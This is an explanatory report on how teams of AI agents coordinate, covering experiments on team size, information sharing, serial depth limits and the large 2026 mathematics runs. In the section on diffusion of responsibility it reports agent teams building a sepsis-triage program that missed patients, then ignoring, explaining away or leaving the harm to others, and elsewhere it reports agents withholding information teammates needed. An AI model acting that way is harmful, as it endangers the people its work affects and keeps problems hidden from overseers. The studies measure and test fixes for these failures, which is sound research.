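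Agensh worked, which is surprising given how badly Cursor's leaderless team had failed. It probably benefited from a newer model and from Git, which lets agents work at the same time and resolve conflicts afterwards. Starting the agents one by one also reduced collisions. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a game, 18 created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

In Anthropic's later versions of this experiment, how well agents combined their work depended heavily on the model. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of changes that agents managed to merge fell steeply as the team grew. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because they kept to their own files. Only agents using Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged reliably. Assigning roles or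 appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

### When a larger team does no better

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, found no benefit from increasing team size from 64 to 256 agents. The average quality of their answers, on a 0-to-1 scale, was 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256, a difference well within chance, although the larger teams cost 4.6 times as much. In the teams of 256, about 45 percent of the agents decided that they had nothing to contribute. But the tasks were simple, artificial ones with a handful of steps, the smaller teams were already close to the maximum score, and a language model did the grading. The result therefore mainly confirms that simple tasks don't need very large teams.

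Dochkina compared ways to organise 16 agents on complex planning tasks. Teams in which a coordinator assigned everyone a role scored 0.767, while teams in which each agent read the finished work of all those before it and then chose its own role scored 0.875. In an earlier test with eight agents, teams whose members all chose at the same time did worst, because they duplicated one another's roles. The best method, however, has agents work one after another rather than in parallel, so the last of 10,000 would wait for 9,999 others. Dochkina suggests letting small groups take turns instead, but hasn't tested how much quality that would preserve.

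Some of the apparent benefit of cooperation comes from the freedom to choose what to work on. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Using Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, about three times as many per token as independent agents assigned to particular parts of the code, which found 21 with 6.5 million. But roughly half of the team's flaws lay outside the areas assigned to the independent agents, and within those areas the two methods did about equally well per token. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so an operator could find more by running both.

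### Information that agents keep to themselves

A good channel for sharing helps only if agents use it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game in which ten copies of a model need information from one another to finish tasks. Agents lose nothing by sending a piece of information, a public list shows who has each piece, and the instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds by always promptly asking for pieces, sending them and submitting its work.

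OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 percent of that total, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 79 percent. To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. o3's score rose to 95 percent when the system answered every request automatically, but was 15 percent when the system made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them. This showed that o3 could do the tasks but often didn't send what others needed.

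A small bonus for sharing helped models that withheld information, and step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the output of those that had trouble carrying out the tasks. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and agents in the game gain nothing individually by helping, so the failure may be less common in a team that shares a single codebase.

Anthropic found a related problem in newer models. It had groups of four agents discuss two options and vote for one. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent showed that the other was better. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other models between 17 and 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. In the failures, the agent with the decisive fact either didn't mention it or gave way once the others agreed.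 This is a serious weakness for research teams, where a thread that finds an error may have to overrule thousands of others that missed it.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Dividing the work can also leave nobody responsible for the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same Claude model, one acting as manager and eight as programmers. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a condition that is fatal if missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and lower costs.

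Teams tended to sacrifice safety. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, 3 points. A model's behaviour on its own, or in a team on another task, is therefore a poor predictor of how a team of its copies will behave.

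Agents in the teams were less likely to test the complete program and notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. This resembles what social psychologists call "diffusion of responsibility", in which people in a group become less likely to act because someone else might. Each agent was following its instructions, which covered only its own part.

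Srinivasan and colleagues tried many changes to the team. The table compares five of the altered teams with the ordinary team, showing the increase in the share of sepsis cases caught, averaged over the models. The last column gives an estimate of how much of each gain came from testing the whole program, discovering harm and trying to fix it.

| Alternative to the ordinary team | Gain in cases caught | Share of gain explained |
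|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing the work. The document seems to have made agents more cautious within their own parts, though it didn't make them test more. Together, the safety lead and the document brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, and on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6. An independent ethics lead had a similar effect on teams of 11 or 12 agents writing business proposals.

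Review didn't work reliably, whether the reviewer was a specialist, another programmer or the manager. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system didn't close the gap, and neither did telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety or requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager. This fits Cursor's experience that a project needs an owner, and it suggests that more checking by more agents won't necessarily make a team safe.

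The evidence that diffusion of responsibility causes the gap is good for the sepsis task but weaker for the news task, where it consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The language model that classified the agents' behaviour was first told how each run had turned out, which could have biased its classifications, although it had to quote evidence from the records. All the models were versions of Claude, and the teams were small enough for one lead to inspect everything. In a team of a thousand, a single safety lead could become a bottleneck like the agent that Cursor removed, and a group of leads might again leave responsibility for the whole system to one another.

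## Steps that cannot be done at the same time

Good organisation reduces the time agents lose to locks, merges and messages, but it can't remove the waiting that the task itself requires. An agent that needs another's result has to wait for it, even if thousands of others are idle.

### Work and depth

A job of seven one-hour steps can be drawn as a diagram, with an arrow from each step to any later step that depends on its result. Steps A, B, C and D depend on no other step, so they can all start at once. Step E depends on A and B, step F on C and D, and step G on E and F. One thread finishes the job in seven hours. Four threads finish in three, because they do A to D in the first hour, E and F in the second, and G in the third, which leaves no work for a fifth thread.

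The total work, *W*, is the time that all the steps would take one after another, which is seven hours here. The serial depth, *D*, is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, which is three hours (A, E, G). However many threads there are, the job takes at least *D*, and *N* threads need at least *W*/*N*. If no thread sits idle while a step is ready, the time is also at most

*T*(*N*) = *W*/*N* + *D*

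Extra threads therefore gain little once *N* is well above *W*/*D*.

The number of steps that must be done in sequence depends on the method as well as the problem, so a long chain in one solution doesn't prove that every solution needs one. Adding 1,024 numbers to a running total takes 1,023 additions in sequence, because each needs the previous result. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, also takes 1,023 additions, but only ten rounds, since all the additions in a round can be done at the same time.

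Models can learn to shorten the chain of steps that must run in order. *Parason* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion weights that opens parallel branches as it reasons. When the longest path through these branches was limited to 2,048 tokens, the model solved 16.8 percent of a set of competition problems after supervised training alone, and 34.7 percent after reinforcement learning that took subtasks into account.

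### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out how severely a small serial part limits a parallel machine. Let *s* be the share of a one-thread job that has to run serially, and suppose the rest divides perfectly. The speed-up from *N* threads is

*S*(*N*) = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

| Serial share | 100 threads | 1,000 threads | 10,000 threads | Unlimited threads |
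|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 19.6 | 19.96 | 20 |
| 1% | 50 | 91 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 500 | 909 | 1,000 |

If 5 percent of a 20-hour job must be done in sequence, 10,000 threads can cut the other 19 hours to about seven seconds, but the sequential part still takes an hour. The whole job is about 20 times faster, and another million threads could save at most seven more seconds.

Moonshot's swarm of up to 100 sub-agents was at most 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. If all 100 were busy whenever the work allowed, Amdahl's formula implies that about 21 percent of the work had to be done in sequence. That share would be somewhat lower if fewer sub-agents were running.

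John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with larger machines take on larger problems. In the same 20 hours, 10,000 threads could do one hour of serial work and then 19 hours of parallel work each, or 190,000 hours of parallel work in total. One thread would need almost 22 years. If *s*′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, the speed-up is

*S* = *s*′ + (1 − *s*′) × *N*

which is about 9,500 when *s*′ is 5 percent.

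Amdahl's formula gives the time saved on a fixed job, which is reading 1, while Gustafson's gives how much larger a job fits into a fixed time, which suits reading 2. Gustafson's formula assumes that the serial part stays the same size as the job grows. That is reasonable for 10,000 unrelated bug reports but doubtful for a single program 10,000 times as large, where later design decisions have to wait for earlier ones. The formula also doesn't help someone who wants one particular answer that is hard because it takes a long chain of steps to reach.

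### Problems that may have no fast parallel solution

Complexity theorists study whether a problem can be solved through a short chain of dependent steps. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class NC contains those that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of that size. For an input of size one million, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so an algorithm whose running time is the cube of the logarithm takes about 8,000 steps.

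Every problem in NC is also in P. Most theorists believe that some problems in P are not in NC, meaning they have no fast parallel solution, but nobody has proved it. The most likely candidates are the P-complete problems, because if any one of them were in NC, every problem in P would be too.

The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a network of logic gates given the values of its inputs. Evaluating the gates in order is easy, but each gate can be evaluated only after the gates that feed it, and nobody knows a general way to skip far ahead in that order.

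In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to machine learning. They call a problem "inherently serial" if it lies outside TC, another name for NC. They hypothesise that for many important tasks, including reasoning, decision making and modelling systems that change over time, progress requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation.

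They illustrate the idea with Sudoku. A solver can fill many squares of an easy puzzle independently, but a hard puzzle requires a chain of deductions because each square depends on others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but only the stack can be finished much faster by adding solvers. The Sudoku threads that sent their numbers to neighbouring squares faced the same limit, because each had to wait for the numbers that determined its own.

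A cellular automaton called Rule 110 is a more precise example. It starts with a row of cells, each 0 or 1. Eight rules determine each cell in the next row from the three nearest cells above it. With one thread per cell, the threads can compute a whole row in one step, but reaching the thousandth row this way still takes about a thousand steps. Some automata have shortcuts. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and a cell 1,024 rows down depends in the same way on only two cells of the first row. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, and predicting it is P-complete, so a comparable shortcut would put all of P in NC.

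### How written reasoning adds depth

A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once but needs the output of the layer before it. A model with 96 layers therefore takes 96 sequential steps per pass, whether the prompt has a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand. Writing 32,768 tokens one at a time takes 32,768 × 96, or about 3.1 million, layer steps in sequence. With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle solve any problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

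In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested three models with between 7 and 32 billion weights. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, but by less than 5 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge. On MATH, as the problems needed longer chains of reasoning, accuracy fell from 45.5 to 15.4 percent without written steps but stayed between 82 and 88 percent with them.

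The experiment is better evidence than the most rigorous theorem on the subject. That theorem, which relies on no unproved assumption, limits what a model can compute in one pass, but Kurtulush calculates that it applies to these models only for prompts longer than about 10^(10^34) tokens.

A model can also gain depth by looping through its layers repeatedly before it answers. *SanSi* (2026) tests such a model on puzzles in which each person says that another is lying or telling the truth. The model reliably followed chains of 3 statements after one loop, 6 after two and 11 after four. A model with about three times as many weights that ran its layers only once did no better than chance on chains longer than those it was trained on.

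A swarm's reasoning can only be as deep as the longest chain of tokens its threads can write one after another in the time allowed, which is about 3 million tokens a day at 35 tokens a second. Passing the reasoning from one thread to another doesn't speed it up, so adding threads doesn't raise this limit, though faster hardware does.

### One long chain against many short ones

Many short chains of reasoning can be a very poor substitute for one long chain. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) prove this for a maze-like task in *Let Me Think!*. The model receives a shuffled list of links between numbered points. The links form two separate networks, and the model must decide which of two end points is connected to the start.

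In the simplest version, each network is a single path of *L* links. Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that a chain of reasoning can look up the neighbours of only one point at a time. A chain with *L* − 1 lookups always finds the answer, but a chain with at most (*L* − 2)/2 is right exactly half the time. A vote among a million of these shorter chains is also right only half the time, because none of their lookups provide any information about the answer.

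In a harder version, each network has *d* junctions in a row, and a short route and a long route connect each junction to the next. A chain must also work outwards from points it has already reached. If each chain has less than about three quarters of the lookups that let a single long chain succeed reliably, the number of chains needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with *d*.

Small models trained on such puzzles behaved much as the theory predicts. In the experimental version, which also had dead ends, a solver choosing exits at random follows the shortest route through *d* junctions with probability 1/(3 × 4^(*d* − 1)), or 1 in 768 for five junctions and 1 in 786,432 for ten. Models that learned to write only the shortest route succeeded at about this rate, so they needed exponentially many attempts to match a single long chain. A model that learned to search and back out of dead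 ends solved the puzzles with one chain.

The limit on lookups is a simplification that Mirtaheri and colleagues support with experiments but don't prove for real transformers. The result also applies only to chains that don't communicate, and threads that divide the maze and share results can avoid the exponential penalty. Suppose 1,024 threads each start with one link of a path. In every round, threads join neighbouring pieces, so the pieces double in length, and after ten rounds a single piece connects the two ends. Finding connections in a network is in NC, so it counts as a parallel problem under Liu and colleagues' definition.

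### How far the argument reaches

The claim that some problems are inherently serial rests on the unproved belief that P is larger than NC. Such beliefs can be wrong, as algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic showed in October 2026 by refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis was a widely used assumption about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) puts the time for *n* variables at about 2 to the power *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), ignoring a constant factor in the exponent, which is only slightly less than exponential.

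The refutation doesn't affect the results on serial depth. Liu and colleagues assume that P is larger than NC. One theorem by Mirtaheri and colleagues, about votes among chains of constant length, assumes instead that constant-depth circuits can't solve everything a computer can solve with very little memory. Their results on paths and junctions rely only on the simplified model of lookups. A proof that P is larger than NC would still be a major advance, since *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes unconditional lower bounds for general computers as far beyond current techniques.

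The belief, even if correct, concerns the hardest cases of a problem as its size grows without limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most practical cases, or give a good enough approximate answer. The chains may also be short. The paper classes school mathematics as inherently serial because its problems resemble circuits of arithmetic steps, but the problems in GSM8K take only two to eight steps. One thread can finish those in seconds, so having to do the steps in order hardly matters.

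Guessing can replace depth with width when the guesses are easy to check. Suppose a job is a chain with *k* intermediate results, and a thread can guess each one correctly with probability *q*. Other threads can then work on every link at once, each assuming that the result before it is right. If all the guesses are correct, the job takes only as long as its slowest link. If they succeed or fail independently, the average number of complete sets of guesses needed is

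1 / *q*^*k*

With *q* at one half, this is 1,024 for ten intermediate results and about a million for twenty. With *q* at 0.9, it is about eight for twenty. Speculative decoding applies this principle to tokens. Mathematicians do something similar when one proves a theorem from a lemma that another is still trying to prove. If the lemma is false, the first mathematician's work may be wasted. Random guessing is hopeless for Rule 110 because a row of 1,000 cells has 2^1000 possible patterns.

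Replacing sequential steps with parallel ones this way usually takes extra tokens. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) describes a method that interrupts a model's reasoning and starts several continuations in parallel to check whether the answer is already settled. The method shortens the wait but uses 3 to 5 times as many tokens.

The hypothesis also applies less directly to problems outside P, where Liu and colleagues expect the number of possibilities to be a bigger obstacle than the length of any chain. As far as anyone knows, searching for a proof of limited length is such a problem. Each candidate is quick to check, but there are exponentially many of them. Serial depth may therefore be a weak limit on the searches that best suit thousands of threads and a proof checker. It is a stronger limit when finding each idea requires working out the previous one first.

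### Longer or wider reasoning for the same tokens

Experiments can compare depth and width by giving both the same number of tokens. The most informative comparison is in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, where Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) at the AI company ByteDance tested a model with 36 billion weights on 456 hard programming problems. After each attempt, the same model judged the program eight times. If any verdict was negative, a thread could revise the program using one of the criticisms. The system then submitted the program with the most favourable verdicts.

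| Arrangement | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | about 60,000 | 34% |
| Several threads, one attempt each | 160,000 | 45% |
| One thread, repeated revision | 160,000 | 49% |
| One thread, repeated revision | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 threads, up to 16 rounds each | 7.6 million | 61% |

Revision used tokens more efficiently because each new attempt could correct a specific error, while the separate threads finished sooner because they ran at once. A single thread stopped improving at about 55 percent, and using 16 revising threads added another 6 points. Those threads worked independently until the final selection, so one agent could have run the same 16 chains in turn, and the gain is therefore not evidence for reading 3.

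Revision did better partly because the system chose poorly among the parallel answers. In a separate test of an earlier version, at least one of eight attempts was correct on 54 percent of problems, but the system chose a correct one on only 48 percent. With a perfect verifier, eight separate attempts would therefore have nearly matched the best result from a single revising thread, using roughly as many tokens.

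Other comparisons favour longer reasoning. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which longer chains beat majority votes on four sets of mathematics problems at equal token counts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tests models on tasks that require many steps. A vote among short answers from a 12-billion-weight Gemma model barely improved on a single short answer, and it fell far short of reasoning at length with the same number of tokens. A vote can't supply an intermediate result that none of the answers reached.

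But making a model continue often wastes tokens. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) finds that, with 16,000 tokens for each method, several separate chains were about 22 percent more accurate than one chain that researchers prolonged by telling the model to wait and think more. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) finds that fresh samples raise coverage much more than repeated self-revision does. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), models that revise their answers commonly get stuck repeating the same ones, and earlier work had not shown that models without special training produce better answers by revising than by sampling in parallel.

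Training probably explains much of this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained their model to criticise and revise its own programs, whereas most of the unfavourable results come from models without this training. A longer chain is useful only if each step adds something the next can use.

The structure of the task matters too. *CHART* (2026) compares two search agents built on the same model, each with about 25 searches per question. One ran a single search per turn, and the other ran several at once. The parallel agent was more accurate, and the sequential one read 2.5 times as many tokens because it reread its growing context every turn. Apparently most of the searches didn't depend on one another.

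When each fact points to the next, whether a single agent or a team does better can depend on the token budget. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions that require linking several facts. With a requested budget of 1,000 thinking tokens, a single agent scored 55 percent and a team whose members worked in sequence scored 51 percent. With 100 tokens, the smallest setting, the team led by 46 to 33 percent. But the team also wrote almost four times as many visible words as the single agent on the same requested budget, so its lead may simply reflect more reasoning.

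## The large mathematics runs of 2026

The experiments described so far used at most a few million tokens on each problem. In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies used far more, up to 130 billion on a single problem, and settled questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. The companies were trying to prove theorems rather than compare ways of organising agents, so their runs are messy evidence about parallelism.

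### How OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The problem has four versions. Versions A and B require a proof that the flow always stays smooth. Versions C and D require an example of a breakdown, and they allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

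OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, and they set agents running the new model to work on all the open prize problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups of different sizes and exchanged messages within their group. Some groups received version A or B of the Navier–Stokes problem and others received C or D, so the company didn't have to decide in advance which answer to look for.

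Other groups worked on easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler question for about 50 hours and found a breakdown that needs no outside force. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes to be the most promising prize problem, so they moved agents to it from the other prize problems and put the Euler result in the agents' prompts.

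At first the researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group, and wrote new prompts based on them. The group that found the proof had received this guidance and ran about 10,000 agents at once. During the effort the researchers also switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further.

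The agents reached the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and checking a version in Lean. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and spins ever faster. The huge terms in the equations cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth. This establishes versions C and D. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) write in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that the written report is 166 pages long and that the Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled".

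### The size and cost of the run

While solving Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Suppose that 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours and produced all of this. The averages are then:

- 130 billion / 10,000 = 13 million tokens per agent;
- 2.7 million / 10,000 = 270 messages per agent, or one about every 20 minutes;
- 13 million / 316,800 seconds = 41 tokens a second per agent;
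- 130 billion / 2.7 million = 48,000 tokens per message.

A speed of 41 tokens a second is normal for a leading model, but the calculation is too simple because it assumes that all 10,000 agents ran from the first launch. The researchers moved agents to Navier–Stokes only after the Euler result, which took about 50 hours. If the Euler agents started at the first launch and the 10,000 started when the Euler agents finished, the large group had about 38 hours and each agent wrote about 95 tokens a second. The totals may also include tokens from smaller groups that worked on other versions of the problem, in which case each of the 10,000 wrote less.

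Thirteen million tokens would fill Kimi K3's context window thirteen times. Unless OpenAI's model has a much larger window, its agents must have repeatedly discarded or summarised their earlier reasoning. They wrote about 36,000 words for each message they sent, so they spent most of their time working alone. A single message could still have had a large effect if many agents read it.

OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at the company, estimated several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million. This excludes the cost of the tokens the agents read, and the internal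 model may cost more to run than Astra.

OpenAI probably spent less. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside guess of about $1 million. The hardware costs worked out earlier for frontier models, 30 cents to $1.70 per agent-hour, give a similar figure of $260,000 to $1.5 million for 880,000 agent-hours, before electricity and staff.

The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems. More than half therefore went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and the announcement reports a solution to only one of these, the Euler question. The other prize problems got less time because the researchers moved agents away from them, so the lack of reported solutions is only weak evidence that the agents could not have solved them.

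### The dispute over credit

The successful strategy came from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to combine an infinite sequence of smooth solutions, which they call layers, into a solution that breaks down. By 2023 they had used it on a version of the Euler equations with a rough outside force. The remaining difficulty was to keep the force smooth.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on this for about a year as a personal collaboration, using both Claude and Codex. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They published it the night before OpenAI's announcement.

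Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI acknowledges that the rumours behind its effort turned out to be about the pair, and it recognises their priority on the Euler equations with a force. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, or that anyone accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that they cannot settle who did what.

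Whoever is right, the agents could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work, and a rumour had suggested to the researchers that prize problems were within reach. Scientific American reports that the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, whereas OpenAI's Euler proof, according to Bubeck, used a totally different one. OpenAI's Euler result may therefore have contributed less to the Navier–Stokes proof than the order of events suggests.

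Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November, as Understanding AI recounts.

### Sixty subagents and the zeta function

A month before the Navier–Stokes run, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. Anthropic reports that Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half.

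The subagents raised the share of zeros that provably lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, but they didn't prove the hypothesis. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement. The two sessions together used 31 million output tokens, about 1/4,000 of the Navier–Stokes total.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic published detailed records of how the main idea arose. Its *How the one-half result was found* (2026) follows a subagent called E2 through the night of 3 August. The orchestrator had just listed seven new directions based on what earlier subagents had found that evening, and it launched four at once. It rated one as unlikely to succeed but enormously valuable if it did.

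E2's assignment was to limit the number of zeros off the line by counting the negative eigenvalues of certain matrices. (Eigenvalues are numbers that summarise how a matrix acts.) The work went as follows:

1. E2 spent seven minutes reading the files of three earlier subagents.
2. Within 50 minutes it concluded that the negative count was zero in every range a computer could reach, so the assigned route was empty.
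3. It turned the idea around and used the positive eigenvalues to show that many zeros lie on the line. After two hours and twenty minutes it had written out an argument that at least half of them do.
4. It tested the argument numerically, wrote a version for hostile referees and listed the ways it could be wrong. The first was "Too strong to be new".

The orchestrator also suspected a mistake, and other subagents checked the argument. The next morning another subagent used a new inequality to raise the figure from one half to two thirds. One referee attacked the subagent's use of the inequality, while a second had to prove the inequality independently before reading anything.

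In this run, threads clearly used one another's results. E2 began with files that a fresh thread would not have had, and the subagent that reached two thirds began with E2's argument. Exploring several directions at once also helped, because nobody could tell beforehand which would work. But the decisive steps came one after another, and a single agent with good notes could have taken them too. At 41 tokens a second, one thread would write 31 million tokens in about nine days. On that estimate, the subagents saved roughly a week.

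### Hundreds of results from single agents

In October OpenAI obtained many more results, mostly without a swarm. It had posed about 4,000 problems to an internal model, and on 6 October it released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to the company, most came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* puts the average computing per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

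*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly converts this to between 1 and 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000, per result. OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42 percent.

The model produced results on about 9 percent of the problems it was given. If failed attempts used as many tokens as successful ones, all 4,000 together took between 4 and 80 billion tokens, which is less than the Navier–Stokes run alone. This shows that a single agent can produce results on many problems without thousands of others working in parallel. It doesn't show that single agents are the better choice for a prize problem, because most of these problems were surely easier than Navier–Stokes.

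A run described as "one agent" may still include some parallel work. A thread running at 41 tokens a second writes about 440,000 tokens in three hours. ChatGPT Pro would have to generate text more than twice as fast, or run several threads behind each answer, to reach even the low end of Leech and colleagues' range.

The hardest October results didn't follow the standard procedure. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions. One is a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, and the other is a proof that the zeta function has no zeros in a region near the edge of its critical strip. Leech and colleagues infer that the second proof took far more than three hours of computing. This is consistent with harder problems needing more reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning has to be parallel.

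Earlier results had also been fairly cheap. In August OpenAI released solutions to ten problems. Nobody had made progress on their main questions for at least a decade, and each solution reportedly cost under $2,000. Willison (2026) points out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

A proof from earlier in the summer used a moderate number of agents. The prompt, described in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, told the model to delegate work to as many as 64 parallel agents and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. Andrew Sutherland thought most of the prompt served to make the model put in enough effort. Swarms may help partly for the same reason, since a model managing dozens of agents can't easily stop after one failed idea.

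Much of the credit for the 3-SAT algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis probably also belongs to the models. Anthropic's paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI released its own refutation ten days later. Since two companies' models reached such a surprising result in the same month, neither model's chance of success per attempt is likely to have been as low as one in many thousands.

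### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis had more human direction than the zeta-function run. thezvi quotes Alpöge's account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The account's timeline starts on 6 October with an OpenAI result on Stepanov determinants and ends on 16 November with a proof of a generalised form of the hypothesis.

Stepanov's argument proves an analogue of the hypothesis in a different setting. It depends on multiplicity, where a function is zero more than once at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right analogous situation. Claude then "far outpaced" him. It proposed imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry functions from one kind of symmetry to another. For a sum over the numbers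 up to *X*, the chain would have √*X* lifts.

Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians see the proof as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines find what neither could find alone. One person with the right idea seems to have done much of what OpenAI's researchers did by moving agents and combining the agents' findings.

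Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing the proof took, an omission that Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) criticizes, but the length of the Lean files suggests a rough estimate. If their 17.4 million lines average ten tokens each, one thread at 41 tokens a second would need 49 days to write them, even with no failed attempts. Only 45 days passed between the start of Alpöge's timeline and the release. On that estimate, several threads must have written the formal proof at the same time, unless ordinary software generated much of it. The files don't show how many threads helped to discover the argument.

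### Work that was easy to divide

Formalising a known proof is well suited to a large team. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how parallel Claude agents translated the proof into Lean in about eleven days in August. The agents posted exact statements of intermediate theorems in a shared graph of their dependencies, so an agent could rely on a theorem that another had not yet proved. Before work on a statement began, other agents usually checked whether it was true, which caught several false ones early.

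The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems, so the team proved one every 32 seconds on average. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but apart from the one-line goal, they wrote no mathematics. On the fifth morning, the agents planned to spend another one to three weeks on Mazur's theorem, a major component, but they finished it that evening. Running many threads clearly saved time here, but mathematicians had already supplied the strategy.

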